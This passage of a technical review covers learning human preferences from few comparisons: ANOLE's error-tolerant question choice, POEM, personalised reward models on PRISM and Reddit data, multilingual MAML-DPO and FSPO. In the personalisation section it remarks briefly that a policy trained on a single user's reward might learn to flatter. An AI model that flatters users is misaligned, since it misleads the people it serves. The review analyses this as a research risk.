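1. Draw 18 candidate embeddings at random from the bell curves of the training tasks.
2. Draw 100 pairs of clips from the recordings made in meta-training and predict how each candidate would answer each pair. Show the person the pair whose answer promises to be most useful.
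3. Add one mismatch to the count of every candidate whose predicted answer differs from the person's. Then choose another pair, until the person has answered ten questions.
4. Give the policy the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

Suppose three of the candidates correspond to running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and the person sees a clip of a robot running at 1.4 and another at 2.2. The predictor's output is the slower clip for someone who wants 1 metre per second, and the faster clip for someone who wants 2 or 3. If the person chooses the faster clip, that answer counts as a mismatch for the slowest candidate. The candidate stays on the list because the answer may have been a mistake.

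All the clips already exist, so the robot doesn't have to move until the person has answered all ten questions.

### Twenty questions with lies

Ren and colleagues took their rule for choosing questions from a guessing game. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, but some of the answers may be wrong. Alfréd Rényi described the game in 1961. Stanisław Ulam later reinvented it and asked how many questions it takes to find one of a million objects if one answer may be a lie. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys the many versions of the game, which differ in the type of question, the amount of interaction between the players, and the limits on errors. In ANOLE's version, the object is the task the person wants.

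As in the circle problem described earlier, halving the list of possibilities with each question works only if every answer is right. In the 1960s, Elwyn Berlekamp found a better quantity to halve, now known as Berlekamp's volume. For each candidate, it assumes that this candidate is the right one, and counts the ways in which the remaining answers could be right or wrong without exceeding the limit on errors:

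$$\text{vol}(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{K_E - \mathcal{E}(z)} \binom{n}{\ell}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions left, $K_E$ is the largest number of wrong answers allowed in the whole game, and $\mathcal{E}(z)$ is the candidate's mismatch count so far. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{\ell}$ is the number of ways to place $\ell$ errors among $n$ answers. A candidate with more than $K_E$ mismatches has a volume of 0. The volume of the whole list is the sum over all the candidates. (The definition in the main text of the paper uses the mismatch count from one question earlier, but the proof uses the current count, as here.)

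Ren and colleagues set the limit at 2 wrong answers out of 10. Before the first question, there is 1 way for all ten answers to be right, 10 ways for one to be wrong, and 45 ways for two to be wrong. Each candidate therefore starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. The table shows how the volume falls during the game.

| Questions left | No mismatches | 1 mismatch | 2 mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
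| 10 | 56 | – | – |
| 9 | 46 | 10 | – |
| 8 | 37 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the first answer, a candidate's volume is 46 if the answer matched its prediction and 10 if it didn't. These add up to 56, its volume before the answer. The same holds at every later step, so each question divides the total volume of all candidates between its two possible answers. ANOLE therefore chooses the pair of clips that divides the total most evenly, so that either answer removes about half of it.

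Once some candidates have mismatches, this differs from halving the list. Suppose five questions are left and three candidates remain. A has no mismatches and a volume of 16, while B and C each have one mismatch and a volume of 6. A strategy that drops every candidate with a mismatch would leave only A, so there would be nothing more to ask.

ANOLE would look for a question on which A's predicted answer differs from B's and C's. If the person gives A's answer, the remaining volume is 11 + 1 + 1 = 13, and if they give the other answer, it is 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. A question on which all three candidates agree would leave a volume of 21 or 7, so in the worse case it would remove much less. The question that separates A from B and C in effect checks whether the earlier answers favouring A were mistakes.

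### What ten answers can distinguish

Ten yes-or-no answers can form $2^{10}$ = 1,024 sequences. If the answers are always right, each sequence can correspond to a different candidate, so ten questions could in principle identify one task out of 1,024. If up to two answers may be wrong, each candidate can produce 56 different sequences. The right candidate can be identified with certainty only if no two candidates share a sequence, so there can be at most 1,024/56 candidates, or 18 after rounding down. Ren and colleagues used this formula to choose the length of ANOLE's list. Reaching the limit would require almost perfectly even splits throughout, and ANOLE has only 100 random pairs to choose from for each question.

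A list of 18 candidates can cover a simple family of tasks fairly well. If the tasks are directions on a plane and the candidates point in random directions, the nearest one is on average 9.5 degrees from the direction the person wants. A robot that runs 9.5 degrees off course still makes nearly 99% of the intended progress. But if the person cares about several things at once, such as direction, speed and posture, 18 random candidates are much less likely to include a good one.

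The guarantee for 18 candidates also assumes a fixed limit on the number of errors, but people can make more errors than the limit allows. In the main experiments, Ren and colleagues used a simulated person who had a 20% chance of answering each question wrongly, independently of the other answers. Such a person makes two mistakes in ten answers on average, but often makes more. The table shows how many candidates the guarantee covers at each limit and how often the number of mistakes would exceed that limit. The last column uses the 6.2% error rate that Ren and colleagues measured in a trial with human answers.

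| Errors allowed in 10 answers | Starting volume per candidate | Most candidates that fit | Chance of more errors, at 20% | Chance of more errors, at 6.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 89% | 47% |
| 1 | 11 | 93 | 62% | 12% |
| 2 | 56 | 18 | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 176 | 5 | 12% | 0.2% |

At a 20% error rate, about 32% of runs contain more than two wrong answers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. ANOLE still picks the candidate with the fewest mismatches in these runs, and it may be correct. But if all 18 candidates are equally likely at the start, no strategy could find the right one much more than 68% of the time. Covering runs with up to two errors for all 18 candidates takes 1,008 of the 1,024 possible answer sequences, which leaves only 16 for runs with three.

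When ANOLE chooses the wrong task, it is more likely to choose one similar to the right task than a very different one, because similar tasks predict the same answers to most questions. Some of these mistakes would hardly matter to most people, such as running at 1.6 metres per second instead of 1.5.

### Results with simulated and human answers

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six families of tasks for simulated running robots. Depending on the family, tasks differed in whether the robot should run forwards or backwards, how fast, in which direction, or to which location. Every method could ask ten questions, and on average 20% of the answers were wrong.

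Two of the alternatives used the same policy and the same kind of candidate list as ANOLE but chose their questions differently. One chose them at random, and the other chose questions that would halve the list of candidates with no mismatches so far. The other two were versions of PEARL whose inference network took pairs of clips, sorted by preference, as input instead of rewards. One of these was meta-trained with 20% wrong answers so that it could learn to allow for them.

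ANOLE did clearly better than all four. When the answers contained no errors, simple halving did just as well, so Berlekamp's volume helps only by making the search more tolerant of mistakes. As the error rate rose, ANOLE's performance fell, but its lead over the alternatives grew.

Asking random questions and counting mismatches also worked better than either version of PEARL. Both versions of PEARL asked random questions, so this part of ANOLE's advantage must come from how it uses the answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that PEARL's inference network could not turn a yes-or-no preference into useful information about the task.

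Other networks can apparently learn to do this. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to take comparisons from a new task as input and choose actions directly. The method needs no list of candidates and doesn't change the network's parameters. The comparisons were between single actions in some versions and whole runs in others. On navigation and robot control tasks, the transformers performed about as well as similar ones that had received rewards. The tests used program-generated labels and different tasks from ANOLE's, so they don't show which method would do better with ten answers from a person.

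For the earlier tasks, Dong and colleagues argue that their method can take about as many labels as conventional training uses on a single task and spread them over many tasks, and that language models could supply some of the labels cheaply. Two of their training procedures need only comparisons, even for the earlier tasks. ANOLE's policy normally trains on the simulator's true rewards, but Ren and colleagues also tried replacing these with the preference predictor's scores. ANOLE still did much better than the versions of PEARL, which had trained on the true rewards. The simulator also generated the comparisons for this training, which the total of ten questions doesn't include.

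In another test, the simulated person's errors followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Few of the pairs were close enough to make mistakes likely, and questions chosen by halving or at random did about as well as ANOLE's. ANOLE's questions therefore help mostly when people slip on easy questions, for example by pressing the wrong key.

The human trial covered three of the six families. The person saw the robots' movements as paths on a flat chart, with an arrow showing the intended direction, and chose the path that fitted it better. The trial had 60 runs and 600 answers. At the measured error rate of 6.2%, only about one run in 50 would contain more than two mistakes. The robots performed better than they had with the simulated person.

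This was an easy test of human feedback. The arrow showed the person what to prefer, so they never had to form a preference. In two of the three families, the robot only had to learn whether to run forwards or backwards, and one correct answer can settle that. Even at a 20% error rate, asking about the direction ten times and following the majority would be right 98% of the time. Ren and colleagues report no human trial of the alternative methods, so there is no evidence yet that ANOLE's choice of questions makes a difference with real people.

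### POEM and the distance between tasks

ANOLE uses a separate network to predict how each candidate would answer. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, arrange the embeddings so that the distances between them provide these predictions. Their method is called POEM. Let $S$ be a measure of how similar two embeddings are, and let $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the embeddings of three tasks. POEM aims for the following property:

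$$S(z_0, z_1) \geq S(z_0, z_2) \iff \text{on task 0, the best policy for task 1 is preferable to the best policy for task 2}$$

Suppose task 0 is to run at 1.5 metres per second. A robot trained to run at 1 metre per second does better on this task than one trained to run at 3, so the embedding for 1.5 should be closer to the embedding for 1 than to the embedding for 3.

In meta-training, an encoder turns records from a task into an embedding, and a decoder turns the embedding into a policy. The training loss has four parts. The first keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution, the second makes the task's reward recoverable from its embedding, and the third trains the policy to match the best policy for each task. The fourth enforces the order by taking three training tasks at a time and applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference $S(z_0, z_1) - S(z_0, z_2)$, with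 the similarity $S$ in place of reward.

On a new task, the person compares the behaviour of two candidate policies. If they prefer the first, the task they want should be closer to the first candidate than to the second, so POEM eliminates the candidates that are closer to the second. It chooses each pair to split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. If the person could want any speed from 0 to 3 metres per second, POEM might show a robot running at 1 and another at 2. A preference for the faster robot eliminates every speed below 1.5, and the next pair might then be 1.8 and 2.7, which divides the remaining range at 2.25.

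In this scheme, the person always watches trained policies, which are probably easier to judge than clips from old recordings. But both policies come from the remaining candidates, so they become more alike and harder to compare as the search goes on.

Xu and Zhu prove that the search converges on the right task, under these assumptions:

- The embeddings of tasks in the family follow a standard normal distribution.
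- Two functions convert an embedding into the inputs for the reward and policy networks, and they satisfy the order-preserving property.
- The policy network produces the optimal policy for each task.
- Some embedding $z^*$ gives a policy that is optimal for the new task.
- The person's error is at most $\epsilon$.
- The two conversion functions also meet certain "mild conditions".

The theorem concerns the probability density of the remaining candidates at the right embedding. If $p_0$ is the density at the start and $p_k$ the density after $k$ answers, then

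$$p_k(z^*) \geq \frac{p_0(z^*)}{C_1 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k + C_2 \log\frac{1+2\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. If the answers are perfect, $\epsilon$ is 0 and so is the logarithm. Each answer then halves the denominator and doubles the guaranteed density, and the candidates converge on $z^*$.

If the person makes errors, the second term in the denominator stays the same however many questions they answer. At $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the logarithm is 0.85. If both constants were 1, for illustration, ten perfect answers would raise the density at least 1,024-fold, but with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 the theorem could never guarantee more than a 1.2-fold increase. The formula gives only a lower bound, so POEM may do much better in practice, but the theorem guarantees convergence only for a person who makes no mistakes.

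The logarithm in the second term equals the gap in Bradley-Terry scores at which the probability of a choice reaches 50% plus $\epsilon$, or 70% in this example. This suggests that $\epsilon$ describes uncertainty about close pairs. POEM can allow for such uncertainty by eliminating only candidates that are clearly closer to the rejected behaviour, which leaves some wrong candidates near the boundary however long the search continues. A wrong answer to an easy question is more serious because it could eliminate the right candidate, which an elimination rule cannot restore. ANOLE would only add one to that candidate's mismatch count.

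The other assumptions describe an ideal result of training. Xu and Zhu prove that an order-preserving encoder exists, but training only approximates one. A policy network is also unlikely to be exactly optimal for every task in a continuous family.

Xu and Zhu tested POEM on two running robots with target speeds, a humanoid with target directions, and a set of robot arm tasks from Meta-World, with up to ten questions per task. They report that it performed substantially better than the methods they compared it with. They measured average reward even on the arm tasks, where a success rate would have shown more clearly whether ten answers are enough to complete a task.

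### Mistakes that agree with each other

Neither method can correct a consistent error. Suppose someone wants a robot to run at 1.5 metres per second but watches videos that play 20% too slowly. They will prefer clips in which the robot really runs at about 1.9. A candidate with that speed can match all ten answers, so ANOLE would choose it, and POEM's eliminations would lead to the same speed.

The error rate might not look alarming either. The answers are still right when both clips are much too slow or both much too fast, and wrong only on questions that separate 1.5 from 1.9. Perhaps two or three of the ten would be wrong, about as many as in Ren and colleagues' simulations. But these errors all favour the same candidate, whereas random errors would probably favour different ones.

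Berlekamp's volume allows for errors in any position, including the worst ones. Ren and colleagues designed one pattern of errors to disrupt search strategies, in which the first two answers are always wrong. With eight questions left, the right candidate then has a volume of 1, compared with 37 for a candidate with no mismatches, but it can still win if the remaining answers are correct. With the slow video, however, the later answers are no more reliable than the earlier ones, because the search moves towards the speeds that the person misjudges.

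One possible remedy is to make each candidate a combination of a task and a bias. This would leave room for fewer tasks among the 18 candidates. It also couldn't distinguish someone who wants 1.5 and watches a slow video from someone who wants 1.9 and watches a normal one, because both give the same answers to every question, so someone would have to check the video player.

### Tasks that are not on the list

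ANOLE chooses from 18 candidates, all drawn from the embeddings of its training tasks. Ren and colleagues imposed this restriction because an unfamiliar embedding could make the policy behave unpredictably. The robot therefore always does something it has practised, even if the person wants something else. For example, a robot trained only to run will still run when the person wants a backflip. POEM's theorem excludes this case by assuming that a suitable embedding exists.

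With ten well-chosen questions, the mismatch count usually won't be high enough to warn that the list of candidates is unsuitable. Under ideal questioning, 1,008 of the 1,024 possible answer sequences are within two errors of some candidate, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would match a candidate that closely 98% of the time. Efficient questions use every answer to choose between the candidates, which leaves none to test whether the list is suitable. A simple check would be to let the robot perform the chosen task and ask the person whether that is what they wanted.

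ANOLE also assumes that the robot and its surroundings are the same as in training. PEARL can adapt to a robot with different physical properties, because the robot's movements reveal the difference. ANOLE collects no new experience before it makes its choice, so it would not detect a damaged leg.

A transformer used in place of the list still depends on familiar tasks, since Dong and colleagues also assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Methods that receive rewards can handle somewhat less familiar tasks. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose memory keeps learning during a new task. The agent succeeded more than 50% of the time on Meta-World tasks from families absent from its training, but it received a reward after every step, over several attempts at each task.

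## Reward models adapted to individual users and languages

Language model users often want different responses to the same prompt. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from around the world to hold live conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, received up to four responses from different models, and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, and asked for some conversations about personal values and controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement.

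People disagreed even when they had asked the same question, such as whether God exists. No single model would have been the first choice of a majority. Among the US participants, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others picked at random. Some of the variation is noise, because a slider is hard to use consistently.

### How one reward model combines many people

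An ordinary reward model doesn't know who made each comparison, so it has to merge everyone's preferences into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

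Here $n$ is the number of options, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. Training stops when each option's average predicted win rate matches its actual one. Since an option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, the rewards must rank the options in the same order as their actual win rates.

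Suppose a chatbot can reply in three ways to people who have just lost their jobs. Most users slightly prefer a joking reply, but 30% find it deeply hurtful.

| Reply | Value to 70% of users | Value to 30% of users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | 3 | −20 | −3.9 | 70% |
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Long | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 15% |

The joking reply gets the highest reward, although it is by far the worst on average. The reward doesn't reflect the −20 because a comparison records only which reply a person prefers, not how strongly. If the minority valued the joke at 0 instead, they would make the same choices, and the joking reply would have the highest average value, at 2.1. No method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons can't, in general, identify the option with the highest average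 value. Their own example is a college admissions chatbot that learns not to mention a grant for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

The Borda count also depends on which other options are available. If we add a rambling reply that everyone ranks just below the long one, the joking reply still wins 70% of its comparisons, but the plain reply's average rises to 77%, so it gets the highest reward even though nobody has changed their mind. The majority could return the joking reply to first place by falsely ranking the plain reply last of the four. Voting theorists have long known that voters can benefit from this kind of lie under the Borda count.

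Asking people how strongly they feel would solve the problem in the table, but it would also encourage them to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm. Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

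A cautious score like this is still the same for everyone. DPO in its usual form has the same limitation, because it often assumes that all annotators share the same preferences (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*). To score responses differently for different people, a reward model needs information about whose preferences it is predicting.

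### A few shared rewards, mixed for each person

Nobody gives enough feedback to train a whole reward model of their own. Recommender systems face a similar shortage, and they deal with it by describing each customer as a mixture of a few tastes learned from everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this idea to reward models. The reward for user $i$ is a weighted sum of shared base rewards $\phi_k$:

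$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{i,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

The system learns the base rewards from many users' comparisons, along with a set of weights for each user. For a new user, it keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each person's ideal response as a point in space and assumes that the person prefers responses closer to it. Each ideal is a blend of a few shared prototypes, so a new user again needs only a set of weights. In a test on Reddit summaries, PAL predicted new users' choices with 92% accuracy after ten comparisons each, while a personalised form of DPO reached about 55%. But the labels came from a simple rule that a majority of users always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so the task was mainly to identify which group a user belonged to.

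Data from real people may contain less disagreement than expected. Chen and colleagues found that PAL could beat earlier reward models on existing data even with a single prototype, which cannot represent differences between people. They suspect that strict labelling instructions made the annotators' answers uniform.

Both methods require the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, which limits the users they can represent. If one base reward favours warmth and the other favours detail, no allowed mixture describes someone who dislikes both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will fail for users whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes.

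The evidence for LoRe on real users is contradictory. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe reaches 71.0% accuracy for new PRISM users with fewer than four comparisons per person, compared with 61.0% for a single shared reward model. When another group reran both methods on PRISM, LoRe scored 63.1% and the shared model 64.2%. Both groups removed users with fewer than six conversations and took their features from the same pretrained reward model. LoRe's two scores differ by nearly eight points, but results vary by only about one point between random splits of the data. LoRe's large gain on PRISM is doubtful until someone explains this difference.

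### Treating each user as a task

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), who reran LoRe, were testing their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, in *One Adapts to Any*. The method keeps the weighted sum of base rewards but trains it with MAML's two loops, described earlier for the robot arm. Each user is a task. The inner loop changes only that user's weights, and the outer loop improves both the starting weights and the base rewards.

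Suppose there are two base rewards, one for detail and one for warmth (real base rewards have no such names). If a new user prefers a warm, brief response to a cold, detailed one, a gradient step raises the weight for warmth and lowers the weight for detail, as in the two-feature robot example. The model then gives warmth more weight in this user's other comparisons too. The system needs to store only two numbers for this user. Because the update doesn't force the weights to form a mixture, they can also become negative, so Meta Reward Modeling can in principle represent someone who dislikes what a base reward favours.

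Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM users and on 40 of the labellers who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit TLDR data set. They trained the shared parts of the model on comparisons from half of the users (the "seen" group), and used comparisons from the other half (the "unseen" group) only to adapt those users' own weights. They then tested the model on held-out comparisons from every user, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

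Across all PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a single shared reward model. The table shows the results for unseen users. The two Reddit columns differ in how many comparisons each seen user contributed to training.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per seen user | Reddit, 150 per seen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
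| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older features | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The improvement on PRISM is about nine more correct predictions per thousand, and personalisation accounts for only part of it. The 65.3% result relies on features from a newer pretrained reward model than most of the other methods used. With the older features, the method scored 64.9% across all users, half a percentage point better than the shared model.

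Other attempts to personalise did no better. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argued that averaging over different people produces inaccurate rewards for subgroups. Their method summarises a user's past choices in a short vector and gives it to the reward model as an extra input. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it scored 64.0% for unseen PRISM users, slightly below the shared model. A method that describes the user in the prompt, covered in the next section, scored 64.5% at best.

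Meta-learning improved accuracy more than any other part of the method. When Cai and colleagues removed it and trained each user's weights independently, accuracy for unseen users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is worse than with no personalisation. With so few comparisons, weights fitted from scratch apparently reflect noise more than the user's preferences. A good starting point reduces this problem, partly by keeping the weights close to values that suit most people.

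Adaptation probably changed each user's reward model only slightly. On PRISM, the inner loop took one step with a learning rate of 0.001, and the first step of the optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by about that amount. The adapted model therefore stays close to the shared starting point unless the base rewards produce large numbers. Adaptation still had some effect, because accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons. Using more than two base rewards brought no noticeable gain. People surely differ in more than two ways, but a handful of comparisons from each may be too few to show it.

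### What a score below chance can mean

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some users, so Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy on the worst-scoring tenth of users. In the test that removed parts of the method one by one, the full version predicted only 37.9% of these users' choices correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

This doesn't necessarily mean the reward model misunderstood them. Suppose the model has a 65% chance of correctly predicting each choice by every user, and each user has ten test comparisons. Some users will score 3 or 4 out of 10 by chance. The lowest-scoring tenth of users would average about 37%, almost the same as the measured figure, even though no user is harder to predict. With 20 test comparisons per user, the lowest tenth would average about 46%, so an average of 38% would be evidence that some users really are harder to predict.

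PRISM plausibly has around ten test comparisons per user, since it contains about 18 rounds of rating per participant and half would go into the test set. The Reddit labellers had nearly 1,900 test comparisons each, so luck should have little effect on their scores, and Cai and colleagues mention scores below chance only for PRISM. Luck could be tested directly by identifying the worst-scoring tenth of users on half of the test comparisons and scoring them again on the other half. If luck explains the result, their accuracy on the second half should be about 65%.

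If a reward model's accuracy for some users stayed at 38% on new comparisons, the model would have to be predicting their consistent preferences backwards, and reversing its predictions would make it right 62% of the time. Random answers couldn't explain the score, because any model is right about them half the time. A few comparisons from such users ought to help the model adapt to them.

### Giving hard-to-fit users more weight

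Ordinary meta-learning minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group with unusual preferences. Meta Reward Modeling tries to prevent this by giving users more weight in the outer loop if their loss is still high after adaptation. User $i$'s loss $L_i$ is multiplied by

$$\sigma\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, each update used two users, the threshold was their median loss, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. If one user has a loss of 1.2 and the other 0.2, the median is 0.7. The first user gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The first user's share of the total loss rises from 86% to 94%.

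The measured benefit of this weighting is small. Without it, accuracy for unseen users fell from 64.9% to 64.5% overall and from 37.9% to 37.2% for the worst-scoring tenth, a change smaller than the usual variation between random splits. Focusing only on the hardest tenth of each batch lowered overall accuracy without helping the worst-scoring users.

The idea is still appealing, because it could protect people like the 30% who hated the joking reply. If these users are a small part of the training data, training may never produce a base reward that detects jokes, and no weighting of the base rewards could represent their dislike. Giving these users more weight in the outer loop makes the base rewards more likely to include what they care about.

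But a high loss can also come from careless or dishonest answers, and Cai and colleagues describe hard users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". Someone who answers by tossing a coin has an average loss of at least 0.69 however well the model is trained, so hard-user weighting will often count them more than a person whose answers make sense. The RIME filter, described earlier for robots, does the opposite by ignoring most answers to which the reward model assigns a low probability, but it risks ignoring sincere answers from someone with unusual preferences.

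Random answers mostly add noise, but a group of accounts giving the same false answers could do more harm. The model would predict their answers poorly, so those answers would count for more, and they would all shift the model in the same direction. Each account's own weights affect only that account, but all accounts share the base rewards and the starting weights.

Asking each user a few questions twice would help distinguish unusual tastes from carelessness. A person with unusual tastes should usually give the same answer both times, while a careless one often won't. Consistent liars would also pass this test, so developers would need other evidence to detect them, such as many new accounts giving identical answers.

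Even an honest and consistent user can end up with a bad reward model. Cai and colleagues note that a reward learned from one person's limited feedback is especially easy to exploit and could reinforce that person's biases. A policy trained on it might learn to flatter, a problem covered in a later section. Their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts choices, so they don't show whether people would prefer the responses of a language model trained on these rewards.

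### Languages as tasks

Meta-learning can also treat a language as a task. Developers have collected many comparisons in only a few languages. In July 2026, Lin, Son and colleagues tested whether training on those languages could prepare a model to learn from 100 comparisons in another one (*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*).

The method has two versions, MAML-RLHF and MAML-DPO. MAML-RLHF meta-trains a reward model on several languages, adapts it to a new language, and then uses it to train a policy in the usual way. MAML-DPO meta-trains the policy itself with the DPO loss, then continues with ordinary DPO on comparisons in the new language. Both use a first-order approximation to avoid the heavy computation of MAML's second derivatives. For the larger of the two language models tested, meta-training MAML-DPO took 23 hours on one graphics processor, and adapting to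 a new language took half an hour.

The main alternative to meta-learning was pooled training, which uses the same comparisons from the other languages but has no inner loop. Both methods then adapt to the new language, so comparing them shows what meta-learning adds beyond having more data. The table gives results for Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, after DPO on 100 comparisons in the new language. The other languages in training were all Romance languages, such as Spanish and Italian. Each figure is how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's.

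| New language | DPO on 100 comparisons only | Pooled training first | MAML-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 54% | 66% | 67% |
| Catalan | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| Slovak | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Arabic | 54% | 61% | 75% |
| Indonesian | 49% | 64% | 77% |
| Malayalam | 54% | 57% | 65% |
| Kannada | 59% | 57% | 78% |

French and Catalan gained a lot from the other Romance languages, but for these two languages meta-learning added almost nothing to pooled training. It added between 8 and 21 points for the five unrelated or more distant languages. The RLHF version shows a similar but less regular pattern. It reached 82% in Indonesian, compared with 49% for ordinary RLHF and 44% for pooled training, while in Slovak all three methods scored between 75% and 78%.

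### When a language with few labels gains from others

The advantage of MAML-DPO over pooled training depends on the model and on how much data the new language has. With BLOOM, a 2022 language model with 7.1 billion parameters, MAML-DPO won by only one to five points in three Romance languages when 100 comparisons were available. With 40,000 comparisons, pooled training did better in all three. A starting point designed for fast adaptation helps less when a language has that much data. But on the smaller Gemma model, MAML-DPO stayed ahead even with 40,000 comparisons.

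Meta-training on languages similar to the target language showed no clear advantage. Lin and colleagues adapted BLOOM to French after meta-training it on Romance languages, on a mixture of Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on a mixture of Chinese and three Indian languages. The differences between the three groups were within the margin of error. The skills that transfer may therefore be fairly general, such as following the instruction and finishing the answer, and have little to do with vocabulary or grammar.

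The paper's theory also leaves out linguistic distance. For simplified models in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, Lin and colleagues prove that MAML-DPO adapts faster than ordinary DPO if the inner step size is small enough. They also prove that the advantage is greater when the original model is further from what people in the new language prefer.

Whether meta-learning beats pooled training depends on the starting point each provides for adapting to a language. Pooled training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss, which may not lie at the centre of the individual languages' best parameters because some languages affect the average more than others. Meta-learning helps if it moves the starting point from the pooled solution towards that centre, and the proof assumes that it does. A developer can't easily check this assumption in advance, so the practical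 test is to run both methods and evaluate them on held-out comparisons.

The win rates call for some caution because the judge was another reward model, trained on the full set of preference data. A high win rate shows that a model learned those preferences from few examples, but not that speakers of the language would like its responses. The untrained Gemma model was also easy to beat. When the researchers asked it in Romanian for three marketing strategies, it answered in English, mostly with questions. After MAML-DPO on 100 Romanian comparisons, it answered mainly in Romanian and gave relevant suggestions, but with malformed phrases and repetition. Part of the gain may come from learning to reply in the right language, which most current large models already do.

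Standards for a good answer were probably also similar across the languages in these tests. The main data set derives from Alpaca, a collection of English instructions, so it may not reflect much of what speakers of each language would ask. Lin and colleagues warn that their method can carry biases and safety standards from languages with plenty of data into those with little. When speakers of the new language disagree with such a standard, 100 comparisons can correct it only if some of those comparisons happen to test it.

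## Language models that infer a user's reward from examples in the prompt

Meta Reward Modeling and MAML-DPO adapt by changing parameters, but a language model can also adapt to examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. A user could paste in a few pairs of answers, mark the one they prefer in each, and ask the model to answer a new question to suit the same taste. A small language model with no special training is only moderately good at this. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained one specifically to do it in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation).

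### Training a model to use the examples

As in Meta Reward Modeling, each user is a task. A training step draws a user $u$ and takes $N$ of that user's comparisons, either four or eight, as the examples $C$. These go into the prompt, followed by the question from another comparison that the same user made. The loss measures how well the model predicts the user's choice on that question:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_1, y_2, c),\, C}\big[\, L_{\theta}(x, y_1, y_2, c \mid C)\,\big]$$

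Here $x$ is the new question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $c$ records which one the user chose. The loss $L_\theta$ is either the DPO loss described earlier or a similar loss called IPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses widens, while the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises if the gap grows beyond it.

Unlike MAML, FSPO has no inner gradient step, so the network has to learn to turn examples into a prediction. The training data only need to show which comparisons came from the same person. Because DPO and IPO train the policy directly, the model that predicts a user's choices can also write answers for that user.

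In a second version, the model first writes a short description of the user from the examples, then uses both the examples and the description to answer. To train the model to write these descriptions, Singh and colleagues sampled several and preferred those closest in meaning to the user's true description. This requires a true description of every user in the training data, which is easy to supply only if the users are invented.

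The descriptions can be quite imprecise. In one published example, the invented user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes van life and wants long-term financial security. The model described someone who loves nature and values human connection above material wealth, and recommended volunteering in community gardens and nature reserves. Its output reflected her interest in well-being but left out travel and writing.

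### How many users a few answers can separate

Answers to $N$ either-or questions can form at most $2^N$ different sequences, so, as Singh and colleagues point out, they can separate at most $2^N$ kinds of user, which is 16 for four answers and 256 for eight. Singh and colleagues' largest set of invented users has 1,500 members, and picking out one of them would take at least 11 answers.

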